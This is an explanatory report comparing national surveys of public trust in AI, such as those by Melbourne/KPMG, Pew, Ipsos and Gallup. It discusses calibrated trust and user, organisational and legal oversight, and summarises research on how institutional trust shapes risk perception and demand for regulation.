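# Trust in AI across countries and its consequences for oversight

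## What trust and oversight mean here

Countries differ widely in how much their people trust artificial intelligence (AI), the companies that build it and the governments that regulate it. These differences matter for safety because trust affects how much people use AI and how closely they watch it. People who trust a system too readily may miss its failures. Trust in institutions may also make it easier for people to agree on rules for AI and follow them, and both effects could occur in the same country.

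People in countries with high social trust are often unwilling to trust AI. Finland is a trusting country by the usual measure, with 62% of Finns trusting other people, according to the World Economic Forum's *Do you trust other people?* (2016). Yet only 25% of Finns were willing to trust AI systems, the lowest share among the 47 countries in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. Nigeria had the highest share, 79%, although a large majority of Nigerians say most people cannot be trusted, according to the Pew Research Center's *Where most people trust others and where they don’t around the world* (2025). India and Turkey also combine low trust in other people with high trust in AI. Norway is one exception to the pattern, since Norwegians are among the most trusting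 of one another and more than half of them are willing to trust AI.

Trust here means a willingness to rely on someone or something, and so to risk harm, in the expectation that it will perform well. Taking a dose of medicine on a chatbot's advice therefore requires trust, but asking it for a birthday poem does not, because nothing is at risk. Trustworthiness is the competence, honesty and reliability that would justify trust, whether or not anyone gives it. On one view, trust is valuable only when the person or thing trusted is trustworthy.

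Surveys can measure whether people trust AI systems and consider them trustworthy, but the answers are not evidence that the systems work or deserve trust. In one survey across 47 countries, Gillespie and colleagues found that 58% of people regard AI systems as trustworthy, while 46% are willing to trust them. They attribute the gap to risk, because trusting a system means relying on its output or giving it personal data, and calling it trustworthy involves neither.

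### Strangers, institutions and AI systems

The word "trust" covers at least three attitudes in this debate, and they have different objects.

Generalised trust is the belief that most people, including strangers, can be trusted. The standard question for measuring it comes from the World Values Survey, a long-running series of national polls. Respondents choose between "most people can be trusted" and needing to be very careful. More than 60% of respondents in Norway and Sweden choose the trusting answer, compared with fewer than 10% in Colombia, Brazil and Peru, according to Our World in Data's *Trust*.

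A country's score on survey questions about trust in other people may reflect how people there behave, as well as how they see each other. Our World in Data describes a study from 2000 in which Glaeser and colleagues compared people's survey answers with their choices in experiments for real money. The answers only weakly predicted whether a person would trust someone else, but they did seem to predict whether the person was trustworthy. Answers about trust in AI don't indicate how AI behaves, except through whatever experience respondents have had of it.

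Institutional trust is confidence in bodies such as government, courts, regulators and companies. Pollsters usually ask about one body at a time, and the choice of body changes the result. The OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, reports in *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026) that across 33 countries, 40% of people have high or moderately high trust in their national government and 43% have little or none. The police, the courts, local government and the civil service are all trusted significantly more. Regulators and technology companies matter most for AI. The polling firm Ipsos, whose results appear in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), asks people whether they trust companies that use AI to protect their data, and whether they trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly. Such questions mix confidence in an institution with opinions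 about the technology, since someone may trust the tax office but doubt that any ministry understands language models.

Trust in AI here means people's stated willingness to rely on AI systems. Gillespie and colleagues gave each respondent a definition of AI, then randomly assigned them one of four subjects: AI that generates text and other content, AI in healthcare, AI in hiring and promotion, or AI in general. They asked how willing the person was to trust it, both by relying on its output and by sharing information with it. Respondents answered on a seven-point scale from "completely unwilling" to "completely willing", and anyone who chose "somewhat willing" or above counted as trusting.

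That cut-off makes the opening contrast of 25% against 79% look starker than it is. On the seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral, the average is 3.2 in Finland and 5.3 in Nigeria, so the typical Finn is mildly reluctant and the typical Nigerian is somewhat willing. The two populations are not at opposite extremes, though the gap between them is still the widest in the survey.

Researchers disagree about how the three attitudes relate to one another. Much of the research assumes what *Conditional Values* (2026) calls a trust-transfer model, in which people who trust their institutions extend that trust to AI. Consistent with this model, Chen and Wen found in 2021 that low trust in government and business went together with low trust in AI in Taiwan, and *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites their result alongside similar findings from elsewhere. But where officials seem corrupt or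 biased, people may welcome a machine as a fairer and less corrupt alternative. *Conditional Values* cites experimental work by Molina and Sundar in which distrust of humans sometimes raised trust in AI. This could explain part of the Nigerian result, though the Nigerian figures do not test it.

Denmark shows a third possibility, in which high trust in the news does not extend to AI. There 72% of people trust the news and 32% trust ChatGPT, according to *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026). The same paper also clarifies a result from the Melbourne survey. In the statistical model that Gillespie's team built, the strongest influence on trust in AI is an "institutional" factor: a one-standard-deviation rise in it goes with a rise of about 0.62 standard deviations in trust. This factor combines confidence in the organisations that develop AI with belief that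 current AI rules are adequate. It is a poor measure of trust in courts or parliaments, so the result is weak evidence for trust transfer, especially since people who think AI is in good hands would be expected to trust it more.

In this report, a "high-trust society" is a country with high generalised and institutional trust, whatever its people think of AI. Finland and Norway are both examples.

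### Calibrated trust

Engineers who study how people work with automated machines have argued since the 1980s that trust should be calibrated, meaning that it should rise and fall with the machine's actual reliability. Over-trust means relying on a machine more than its reliability justifies, and under-trust means relying on it less than that. Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Trust is Enough?*, connect over-trust with misuse of a technology and under-trust with failure to use it.

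Suppose a tool gives 100 answers and 90 of them are right. Ana accepts them all, including ten errors she doesn't notice. Ben rejects them all, including the ninety good ones, and does the work himself. If he is right 80% of the time, he makes twenty errors. Ana over-trusts the tool and Ben under-trusts it, and in this case under-trusting leads to twice as many errors.

Calibration depends on knowing where the tool fails. If a tool gets 90 of 100 answers right, and eight of its ten errors fall among twenty questions of a recognisable kind, such as those involving dates, a user who checks only those twenty can catch eight errors and miss two, with a fifth of the effort of checking everything. Accepting ninety answers at random would let in about nine errors and reject about nine good answers. A calibrated user also checks less when an update makes the tool right 99% of the time, and more when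 she moves to a task where it is right 60% of the time. Ana and Ben do not adjust in either case.

Whether to check also depends on the stakes. Suppose a check takes effort *c*, an error that slips through does harm *L*, measured in the same units, and a check always finds the error. Then checking is worthwhile when 0.1 × *L* is greater than *c*, that is, when the harm from an error is more than ten times the effort of a check. Ana's habit is sensible for film recommendations but reckless for drug doses. So a person who does not check is not necessarily over-trusting, which makes it harder to infer carelessness from behaviour.

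Turning this into a survey score is harder. Beltrão and colleagues showed 938 people short videos about police facial recognition or payment by face scan, then measured their trust with a nine-item scale and with plain-language answers ranging from "I completely do not trust it" to "I trust it completely". The researchers treat moderate to fairly high trust as healthy and both extremes as warning signs. That is a reasonable default for a decent product, but for a bad one the calibrated score would be the lowest, and people who have only seen a video cannot know which kind they are judging. The researchers insist that the scores need to be interpreted in context.

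National averages can also hide poor calibration. If half of a country were Anas and half were Bens, its average trust would look moderate even though nobody's trust was calibrated.

### Oversight at three levels

Oversight means checking and correcting AI. Users and operators do it, so do the organisations that deploy AI, and so do public authorities.

For a user, oversight can be as small as checking a chatbot's summary against the original document and correcting any errors before sending it to a client. In a survey by Gillespie and colleagues, two in three employees said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it.

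An organisation oversees AI when, for example, it sets a policy on which generative tools staff may use and what data they may enter, and acts on breaches. Such oversight is clearly needed, since almost half of the employees surveyed admitted to breaking company policy with AI, including by uploading sensitive company information to public tools. Only two in five said their employer had a policy on generative AI.

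Public authorities oversee AI through law. The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its first obligations, including a ban on social scoring, began to apply on 2 February 2025, and authorities can fine companies that violate them.

One level of oversight can substitute for another. Airline passengers do not inspect the engines because mechanics do, and a regulator inspects the mechanics. Similarly, a population that rarely checks AI output may be careless, or it may have left the checking to someone competent. People who leave the checking to a regulator are trusting that institution, and this trust can be well or poorly calibrated, just like their trust in the tool. Most people may not knowingly choose to rely on a regulator, since a majority in the Melbourne survey were unaware of any law or policy in their country that applied to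 AI.

### What "underweighting risk" would have to mean

Saying that a society underweights the risks of AI means comparing the weight people give those risks with the weight the risks deserve. Surveys measure the first, but judging the second requires a benchmark.

Trust in strangers can be checked against how strangers behave. Researchers can ask people how likely a lost wallet is to be returned, then drop wallets and count how many come back. The *World Happiness Report 2025* (Wellbeing Research Centre, 2025) reports that people return wallets about twice as often as others expect. This suggests that people generally trust strangers too little. The Nordic countries rank near the top for both expected and actual returns, so their high trust in one another has a basis in fact.

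The same test works for a narrow AI tool. A hospital can run a scan-reading program on a thousand past cases with known diagnoses and compare its error rate with the rate doctors assume. There is no agreed benchmark for advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. The worst harms people worry about, such as a large-scale attack using AI or a loss of human control over it, are rare or have never happened, so no one can count how often they occur. Estimates of their probability rest on argument, and informed people disagree.

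Expert opinion does not give a consistent standard for judging how worried the public should be about AI. Stanford HAI compiles surveys that ask American adults and AI experts the same questions. In one, 73% of the experts expect AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, against 23% of the public, so by the experts' standard the public worries too much. In a separate panel on AI capabilities, the public and the experts agree in only 9% of forecasts, and where they differ the public expects slower progress 71% of the time. By that standard, the public is not alert enough to what is coming. The experts are also not neutral judges, since those in the jobs survey had written for or spoken at AI conferences, and many of them presumably make their living from the field.

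Anyone who wants to test whether trusting societies underweight risk must therefore rely on behavior instead. One measure is whether people check what AI gives them, ideally in a setting where the researcher has planted the errors. This measure has to account for the stakes, as Ana's habits show, and people probably overstate how often they check when asked. The other measure is how fast institutions correct failures, counted from the first warning to the day the system stops or the victims get redress. But someone must notice a failure first, and a country that looks hard for errors will have more of them on record. A simple count would make it appear worse than a less careful country. Both measures also concern failures that have already happened, so they can only hint at how a society would handle a new kind of harm.

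## What the surveys show about trust in AI by country

People in poorer countries generally trust AI more than people in richer ones. Gillespie and colleagues found that 57% of people in emerging economies are willing to trust AI systems, against 39% in advanced economies, and pollsters who ask about excitement or worry usually find a gap in the same direction. The reasons for the gap matter for oversight. Indians' trust in AI, for example, may be fairly well calibrated if it comes from using AI that worked, but probably isn't if it comes from having heard little about AI's failures.

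### The four main surveys

Gillespie and colleagues asked about trust most directly. The other pollsters mostly ask about feelings, and their answer options differ a good deal.

For its *AI Monitor*, Ipsos (2026) asks people whether they agree that products and services using AI make them excited and, separately, nervous. A person can agree with both, so the two shares often add up to more than 100%. For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), Pew Research Center instead asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew repeated the question in more countries a year later and added one about jobs. Lippert (2026), *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, reports the results.

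Gallup's survey is the newest of these. *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, by Lau and Nugroho, describes a plan to measure AI awareness, use and attitudes in more than 140 countries in 2026, in partnership with Microsoft, which sells AI products. Lau and Nugroho expected many people to have heard of AI without using it, which makes it hard to write one question that suits everyone. Diego-Rosell (2026), *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, reports Gallup's results for 37 countries.

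| Survey | When | Who | What people answer | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues | Late 2024 to January 2025 | 48,340 people, 47 countries | How willing they are to trust AI | 57% willing in emerging economies, 39% in advanced ones |
| Ipsos | March–April 2026 | 23,532 adults, 32 countries | Whether AI products make them excited, and whether they make them nervous | Excitement from 29% in North America to 64% in Asia-Pacific |
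| Pew Research Center | January–June 2025 | About 33,000 adults, 25 countries | Whether concern or excitement is stronger | Median of 34% more concerned, 16% more excited |
| Lippert (Pew) | February–June 2026 | Over 50,000 people, 37 countries | The same, and whether AI will mean more or fewer jobs | Median of 37% more concerned; 46% expect fewer jobs |
| Diego-Rosell (Gallup) | Published September 2026 | 37 countries | Whether their feelings about AI are positive or negative | More positive than negative in 34 countries |

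A median here is the figure for the middle country when Pew ranks all the countries from highest to lowest.

Pew and Gallup published their 2026 results within a week of each other, each for 37 countries, with opposite overall results. Pew found more concern than excitement almost everywhere, while Gallup found more positive than negative feeling in 34 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Part of the reason is probably Pew's middle answer, equally concerned and excited, which a median of 41% chose. In a hypothetical country of 100 adults, 37 might be mainly concerned, 41 equally concerned and excited, and 16 mainly excited, with six not answering. If the 41 in the middle had to choose between positive and negative, at least 32 would have to choose positive for positive answers to outnumber negative ones. That is possible, since a person can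 worry about AI and still like it overall, but it is a lopsided split. The two firms may also have polled different sets of countries, and Pew asks about AI spreading through daily life, which is narrower than AI in general.

The choice of survey matters less for the United States. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys with different wordings and found more negative than positive views of AI in each.

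### Excitement varies more than nervousness

The regional figures from Ipsos are the most informative of the lot, because the firm measured the two feelings separately.

| Region | Excited | Nervous |
|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific | 64% | 52% |
| Latin America | 56% | 47% |
| Europe | 39% | 50% |
| North America | 29% | 65% |

Outside North America, the share of people who are nervous about AI varies little by region, from 47% to 52%, while the share who are excited ranges from 39% to 64%. Europeans are about as nervous as Asians, but fewer of them are excited. North America is the least excited region and the most nervous by a wide margin.

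In the Melbourne survey, Gillespie and colleagues found that people across countries have similar views of AI's risks and similar experience of its harms. Four in five people worldwide are concerned about negative outcomes such as job loss, misinformation or loss of privacy. Opinions differ more about the benefits. In emerging economies, half of people believe the benefits outweigh the risks. In advanced economies, 38% believe this, 37% believe the reverse and the rest see a balance. Many people in a high-trust country like India therefore see the same dangers as Europeans but expect more in return for accepting them.

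Worry is the dominant emotion about AI in many advanced economies, while optimism is dominant in emerging ones. People in different countries may list the same risks but worry about them to different degrees.

In Pew's 2026 survey, concern about AI is highest mostly in rich countries. АПН's *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), a Russian news report on the survey, puts the share of people who are mainly concerned at 53% in Australia, 52% in the United States and 50% in Canada. The gap between rich and poor countries is even clearer on jobs. In 34 of the 37 countries, more people expect AI to reduce jobs than to increase them over the next 20 years, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026). The share expecting fewer jobs is highest in South Korea and Australia, at 76% each, followed by the United States at 71%. It is much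 lower in poorer countries, and in Nigeria slightly more people expect AI to add jobs (27%) than to cut them (26%).

A low share of people expecting job losses doesn't imply confidence, though. Across the 37 countries, a median of 25% weren't sure what AI would do to jobs, and only 9% expected more jobs. In Thailand and the Philippines, more people chose "not sure" than either answer.

### Countries that break the pattern

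South Korea is an exception among rich countries. In 2025 only 16% of its people were mainly concerned about AI in daily life, the lowest share of the 25 countries Pew surveyed. Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI* names South Korea and Israel as the only two places in that survey where concern did not outweigh excitement. Yet South Koreans tie with Australians as the most likely to expect job losses, and 54% of them think AI will widen the gap between rich and poor, the largest share in the 2026 survey. They seem to expect bad economic effects but feel fairly calm about the technology.

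TechSpot lists only Israel as leaning towards excitement about AI in 2026. АПН also lists Ghana, Nigeria, South Korea and Bangladesh, presumably because it includes small leads for excitement that others leave out.

Brazil is an exception among middle-income countries, with 52% of people mainly concerned about AI, the same share as in the United States. Several advanced economies look more like emerging ones. Gillespie and colleagues report comparatively high use, trust and acceptance of AI in Israel, Norway, Singapore, Switzerland and Latvia.

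Wealthy Western countries also differ among themselves, with English-speaking countries more negative about AI than those in continental Europe. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* reports that 25% of Britons and Americans have a favourable view of AI and 38–39% an unfavourable one. In Spain, 37% are positive and 21% negative. Dessewffy's *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (2026), which analyses a survey of nine countries, finds that 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons think AI is already harming society, compared with 35% in continental Europe.

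Many continental Europeans have not made up their minds about AI, so calling them enthusiastic would overstate these results. In Dessewffy's survey, between 41% and 45% of people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary gave a neutral answer or said they didn't know whether AI was a good thing. Some continental countries also don't fit the pattern. About half of adults in Italy and Greece told Pew in 2025 that they were mainly concerned about AI, and Finland had the lowest trust of all the countries in the Melbourne survey.

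### What has moved since 2024

Opinion of AI products improved in 2025 and then seems to have slipped. According to Stanford HAI, the average share of people who told Ipsos that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. Ipsos then found in 2026 that people were less likely to believe this in 17 of the 28 countries it had surveyed in both years, though that count doesn't measure how large the declines were.

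Nervousness and excitement about AI can rise together. In India, nervousness rose by 14 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, the sharpest rise of any country, while excitement rose by two points, according to Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026). A single trust score can therefore stay flat even as people become more nervous about AI.

The median share of people mainly concerned about AI rose from 34% to 37% between Pew Research Center's two surveys, but the second covered twelve more countries, so this comparison means little. Comparisons within one country are more reliable. In the United States, Pew found that the share of adults expecting AI to reduce jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. The share expecting more jobs stayed at 5%, so the increase came from people who had been unsure or had expected little change.

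In 2025, Pew found that older adults were more likely than younger ones to be concerned about AI in 18 of 25 countries. In Israel, 46% of adults under 35 were mainly excited, compared with 15% of those aged 50 and over. Older people are still more worried in 2026, but АПН reports that the recent growth in concern has come from the young, most visibly in Poland, Sweden, Brazil, Japan and Australia. The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) notes that young people are already more fearful than their elders about jobs in countries including Canada, France, Indonesia and India. If young people's enthusiasm was part of the reason that young populations trusted AI, that source of trust is weakening.

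### Why people in emerging economies trust AI more

Differences in age and education don't explain the gap in trust between emerging and advanced economies, because Gillespie and colleagues found that it remains after they control for both.

They suggest instead that AI offers people in emerging economies greater relative benefits, which encourages them to trust and use it as a way to get ahead. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, a summary of an earlier 30-country wave, gives some support for this. It reports that the countries most excited about AI tend to be those where most people think it will help the economy, such as Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia. The regional figures also fit this explanation, since excitement varies much more than nervousness outside North America.

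Expected gains may not fully explain trust in AI, for two reasons. First, few people expect the gains to come as jobs, even in Nigeria, where barely a quarter do. They may be thinking of cheaper services, better access to information or a stronger business, which the Pew question doesn't capture. Second, the link could run the other way. People who already like AI will probably give optimistic answers about the economy too, and a survey taken at one time can't show which attitude led to the other.

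Differences in AI use could help explain the differences in trust between countries, but the measured gap in use is at least partly an artefact of who answered the survey. Four in five people in emerging economies told Gillespie and colleagues that they use AI regularly, compared with 58% in advanced economies. Half had some AI training or education, compared with a third in advanced economies. When Pew interviewed people at home in India in early 2025, only 14% said they had heard or read a lot about AI. That is hard to reconcile with the very high use that Gillespie and colleagues recorded there a few months earlier. The most likely reason is that their online panel missed Indians who are rarely online.

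Greater use of AI doesn't reliably lead to greater trust in it. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that in Japan, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini each gained 15.5 points in their share of users within a year, and trust in them rose in step. Americans also found more reasons to use AI and more practical benefits from it, but their opinion of it got worse. People who use a chatbot at work every day may come to value it while also fearing for their jobs.

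People in rich countries have heard far more about AI than people in poorer ones, and they are also more worried about it. Around half of adults in Japan, Germany and France had heard a lot about AI by 2025, compared with 12% in Kenya. Moira Fagan, a researcher at Pew, connects this awareness to the fear of job losses, because people who know more about AI are more likely to expect them. But within each country in 2025, the people who had heard most, such as the young and those who are online almost constantly, were generally more excited about AI than others. Something else about rich countries must therefore be making people there more worried.

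National income predicts the broad pattern of trust in AI fairly well, with lower trust in richer countries, but it doesn't explain much about its cause. Gillespie and colleagues list Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both rich by income per head, among the six emerging economies with the strongest pattern of use and trust, along with China, India, Nigeria and Egypt. People in Norway, Switzerland and Singapore, which are among the richest countries in the world, also trust AI more than people in most peer countries do. The common factor among the Gulf states, India and China may be governments that energetically promote AI as a route to growth.

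Another theory is that people in rich countries do more of the office work that language models can do. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* describes a June 2026 poll of 15 countries, by the research firm Public First, that found the most pessimism in advanced economies, where fears for white-collar and entry-level jobs are especially strong. Pew's data partly support this theory. In many middle-income countries, wealthier and better-educated people, who hold the office jobs, are more likely to expect job losses, but much of that difference comes from poorer respondents answering "not sure".

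The exposure of office work to AI probably explains a good part of the fear about jobs, but much less of the reluctance to rely on AI. If exposure drove general distrust, educated people should be the most worried about AI, but Pew found in 2025 that people with less education were more concerned. Greece also fits the explanation poorly, because it is poorer than Britain and France but has a larger share of people expecting job losses (68%, against 61% and 60%).

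Confidence in government better explains the differences between countries. Pew found that people who are enthusiastic about AI are more likely to trust their own country to regulate it. The countries at the extremes fit this pattern, with 89% of Indians and 22% of Greeks trusting their country to do so. Gillespie and colleagues found that people in emerging economies are also more likely to consider existing AI safeguards adequate. But the answers depend partly on who is in power. In the United States, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted their country to regulate AI effectively in 2025, under a Republican president. Confidence in the state also can't explain why views of AI differ widely between Finland and Norway, since their institutions are similarly trusted.

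The remaining explanation is national culture, which is most plausible for the English-speaking countries. They share news, social media and political arguments, and Dessewffy found that left-wing hostility to AI is an Anglo-American phenomenon that has not spread to the European left. This suggests that public debate in English has shaped opinion on both sides of the Atlantic. Language alone can't explain the low trust, since Singapore does its official business in English and is among the more trusting advanced economies. Nobody has tested the idea directly, which would require tracking what people in each country read about AI and how their views changed afterwards.

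Of these explanations, expected benefits and confidence in the people in charge have the most support. But both are attitudes, and people may hold them because they already like AI. This matters a lot for risk, because trust based on expected benefits depends on a forecast that nobody in Lagos or Jakarta has yet been able to check.

### Trust in AI and trust in its makers

Researchers in Tampere, Finland, compared trust in AI with trust in technology companies across twelve countries. They found that people trust AI little and the companies that make it even less, according to Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026).

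In a 30-country Ipsos survey, 48% of people trusted companies that use AI to keep their data safe, while 54% trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. Gillespie and colleagues found that people in all 47 countries they surveyed had more faith in the technical ability of AI systems than in their safety, security or effect on society. Users can judge whether a chatbot's answer was useful, but they can't see what the company does with their conversations or whether it cut corners before releasing the product.

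Morning Consult's figures can be reconciled with the Tampere result, although they seem at first to contradict it. The firm measures net trust in AI brands, the share of people who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it, so a brand that 70% trust and 20% distrust scores +50. The average is about +50 in Africa, South America and Asia. Distrust is concentrated almost entirely in the rich English-speaking countries, and in the United States AI companies are now among the least trusted that Morning Consult tracks. However, people asked about ChatGPT as a brand tend to judge the product, whereas people asked about technology companies tend to think of their power and their handling of data, so the same person can trust ChatGPT and distrust the industry.

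Trust in AI and trust in the companies that make it rise and fall together across countries. People in emerging economies are more willing to trust AI and are also more confident that industry will develop it in the public interest. Within a country, people can still trust the companies less than their products. Users can guard against a chatbot's wrong answers by checking another source, but this doesn't stop a company from mishandling data or skipping safety tests. People who distrust the companies need a regulator or some other outside body to act for them.

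## The case that trusting societies let their guard down

People who trust AI companies, or trust their government to regulate them, have less reason to worry or to ask for rules. On a pessimistic view, citizens of high-trust societies therefore overlook the dangers of a new technology and demand too little of the bodies that should control it.

Trusting societies may let their guard down in two ways. Trust may make a technology seem less dangerous, which psychologists have studied mostly with nuclear power, gene technology and similar hazards. Trust may also reduce the demand for rules, which economists have studied mostly with business regulation. If both are true of AI, a trusting country could fail to notice a danger and also lack the rules that would have contained it.

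### Trust makes hazards seem smaller

Most people can't work out for themselves whether a nuclear waste store will leak, but they can judge the people who run it, and the store seems safer if those people seem competent and honest. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993), the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that public conflicts over hazards come from distrust rather than public ignorance or irrationality, and that technological and social changes in a participatory democracy keep destroying trust. If he is right, a country with little distrust should have fewer such conflicts, and also less of the scrutiny that comes with them.

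*The Influence of Trust and Perceptions of Risks and Benefits* (Siegrist, 2000) proposed that trust affects acceptance of gene technology indirectly. Trust in the institutions that use the technology raises the benefits people expect from it and lowers the risks they see, and these two judgements determine whether they accept it. A shopper who trusts the seed company sees little danger, so she is not knowingly accepting one. This makes the pessimistic view worrying, because people who had let their guard down in this way would not feel that they had.

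In *Perception of Hazards*, Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000) had 91 people rate 25 hazardous technologies and activities for risk, benefit, their own knowledge and their trust in the authorities in charge. Trust correlated strongly with the risks and benefits people saw in hazards they knew little about, but not significantly for hazards they knew well. On this evidence, trust should correlate strongly with the risks and benefits people see in AI, because few people know how it works.

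Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024) repeated the study on a much larger scale in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, and their results contradicted the original finding about knowledge. They published their main analysis plan in advance and asked 1,070 people (students in Germany and the Netherlands, and online survey workers in the United States) to rate 33 hazards, from bicycles to nuclear weapons. People saw less risk in the hazards for which they trusted the authorities more, with perceived risk about 0.16 standard deviations lower for each standard deviation of additional trust. But this link was slightly stronger for hazards people felt they knew well (0.18) than for those they felt they knew little about (0.15), the reverse of the original result.

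The repeat is the better evidence because of its size. It suggests that people who feel well informed about a technology lean on their trust at least as much as people who don't, so schools and public information may not correct for the effect of trust. Pauer and colleagues also found that trust mattered slightly more for hazards over which people felt they lacked personal control, but the difference was small (0.13 against 0.10) and they had not planned this analysis in detail.

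These findings concern trust in authorities rather than in strangers. *Perception of risk* (Siegrist, Gutscher and Earle, 2005) studied general trust in other people, using a random sample of 388 people in Switzerland. Those who believed that others can be relied on saw less risk in various hazards, including new technologies. Siegrist and his co-authors treated this belief as a personality trait, so it presumably comes before any opinion about a particular technology.

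### How much trust explains

The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg has been the main sceptic. In *Limits of Knowledge and the Limited Importance of Trust* (2001), he put the typical correlation between trust and perceived risk at about 0.3, so trust accounts for only about 9% of the differences in perceived risk between people. The belief that technology has many unknown effects explained more, among both the public and politicians. Someone can think the experts are honest and able but still think nobody knows what the technology will do. This belief would protect a trusting society from complacency about AI, if its people held it.

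The best data on countries come from 1996 surveys about nuclear and other risks. *Trust and Risk Perception in Western Europe* (Viklund, 2003) used samples of about 1,000 people each in Britain and Spain, 1,350 in France and 2,050 in Sweden. Swedes trusted the authorities most and saw the least risk, as the pessimistic view predicts. Within countries, the correlation between perceived risk and a broad measure of trust, including trust in corporations, was −0.45 in Britain, −0.33 in Sweden and −0.23 in Spain. Trust therefore accounted for about 20% of the variation in perceived risk among Britons but only about 5% among Spaniards.

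The link was clearest for nuclear power. In Sweden, trust in the authorities' ability to protect people accounted for 12% of the variation in how people saw nuclear risks, but 3% or less for other kinds of risk. Viklund found much higher figures, up to 41% in Britain, when he related trust in the authorities' competence during a nuclear accident to a sense of nuclear security. But those two questions overlap so much that a strong link is unsurprising.

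*Risk Policy* (2003), the doctoral thesis that contains the study, also reports results that fit poorly with the pessimistic view. People in Spain and France who most trusted the authorities to protect them saw more risk than people in Sweden who trusted them least. Something other than trust must therefore explain much of the difference between countries, and a national trust score is a poor guide to how alert a population is. Sjöberg supervised the thesis, so the two sceptics are not fully independent.

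Viklund also asked people how much they wanted various risks reduced. In Sweden and Spain, the answers were almost unrelated to trust, and in Britain the correlation was only about 0.2. Trusting people saw somewhat less danger but wanted about as much protection. People can ask for protection in a survey without giving anything up, so the answers may overstate what they would support if it raised prices or delayed a product. Even so, the result contradicts the simplest version of the argument, in which lower perceived risk leads directly to weaker demand for safety.

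It is also unclear whether trust causes people to see less risk. People who like a technology may come to trust whoever speaks well of it. In *Communicating about the Risks and Benefits of Genetically Modified Foods* (2003), people's attitudes to the foods seemed to determine how far they trusted a source of information, and trust did not seem to change how they reacted to the information. By contrast, Pauer and colleagues cite a study by Visschers and Siegrist in which trust in experts and decision-makers, measured five months before the Fukushima nuclear accident, predicted how the public responded to the risk afterwards. But that trust could itself have come from an existing liking for nuclear power. Siegrist concluded in a later review, *Trust and Risk Perception* (2021), that the importance of trust varies by hazard and by group, and that most of the research consists of surveys, which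 reveal little about causes.

Trust can also raise perceived risk, because people who trust the authorities are most likely to believe their warnings about hazards. So the effect of trust on how people see AI should depend partly on what the people they trust tell them about it.

### Trust reduces the demand for rules

People may be well aware of a danger and still not ask for rules if they expect businesses to behave. The best-known account of this, *Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010), presents a model in which a society's trust and its rules shape each other.

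In the model, families raise their children to be either civic or uncivic. As adults, people can do routine work, which harms nobody but earns nothing extra, or start a business. A business earns its owner between 0 and 1, depending on how productive the owner turns out to be. An uncivic owner also pollutes, cheats or sells dangerous goods, which harms society by more than the business can ever earn. Nobody can tell which owners are civic.

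People then vote on whether to let anyone open a business or to restrict entry. If they restrict it, they need officials, who are no more honest than the rest of the population. A civic official refuses every applicant, because he can't tell the harmful ones from the rest. An uncivic official sells permits for a bribe. Civic owners won't pay it, while uncivic owners will if their business earns more than the bribe.

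A simplified example with invented numbers shows how voters decide. Suppose each honest firm adds 1 to the country's wealth, each dishonest firm takes away 2, and a ban on entry leaves wealth unchanged. If 70 of 100 firms are honest, open entry changes wealth by 70 − 60 = 10, so voters should leave the market alone. If 60 are honest, the change is 60 − 80 = −20, and a ban is better. In general, if a share *p* of firms is honest, open entry changes wealth by *p* − 2(1 − *p*) per firm, which is negative when *p* is below two thirds.

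Voters decide based on how many firms they expect to be honest. Suppose each honest firm brings a gain of 1 and each dishonest firm a loss of 2, and 60 of 100 firms are honest but trusting voters believe 80 are. They expect open entry to bring a net gain of 40 (80 − 40), so they vote against any rules and lose 20 (60 − 80). A more suspicious electorate would have voted for a ban.

The example also shows why people might want more regulation from a state they think is corrupt, when they expect businesses to behave even worse than officials. If only 40 of the 100 firms are honest, open entry would bring 40 − 120 = −80. Under a ban, the honest firms would stay out, but if half of the dishonest ones bribed their way past the officials, 30 would get in, for a loss of 60. The corrupt ban is therefore better than open entry, and a stricter ban would be better still.

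The original model works the same way, but it derives the bribe and the corruption instead of assuming them. Let α be the share of people who are civic and *e* the harm from one uncivic business. Without rules, the average person gains ½ from business and loses (1 − α)*e* to other people's harm (the model also includes a very small bonus for being civic). With rules, a business opens only when an uncivic owner meets an uncivic official, which happens with probability (1 − α)². Officials collect the most by charging ½, which only half of those owners can afford. The owners who pay earn ¾ on average, so the total is (1 − α)²/2 × (¾ − *e*). If *e* is 2, voters prefer rules when less than about 73% of the population is civic. If nobody is civic, the average person loses 0.625 with corrupt rules and 1.5 with no rules.

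Two outcomes are stable because families raise their children to suit the rules they expect. Families that expect an honest society expect open entry, under which a civic child can do business freely and even has a slight advantage. Families that expect a dishonest society expect restrictions, under which a civic child can't open a business and won't take bribes, while an uncivic child can do both. These expectations are self-fulfilling, so one country ends up honest with few rules and another ends up dishonest with many.

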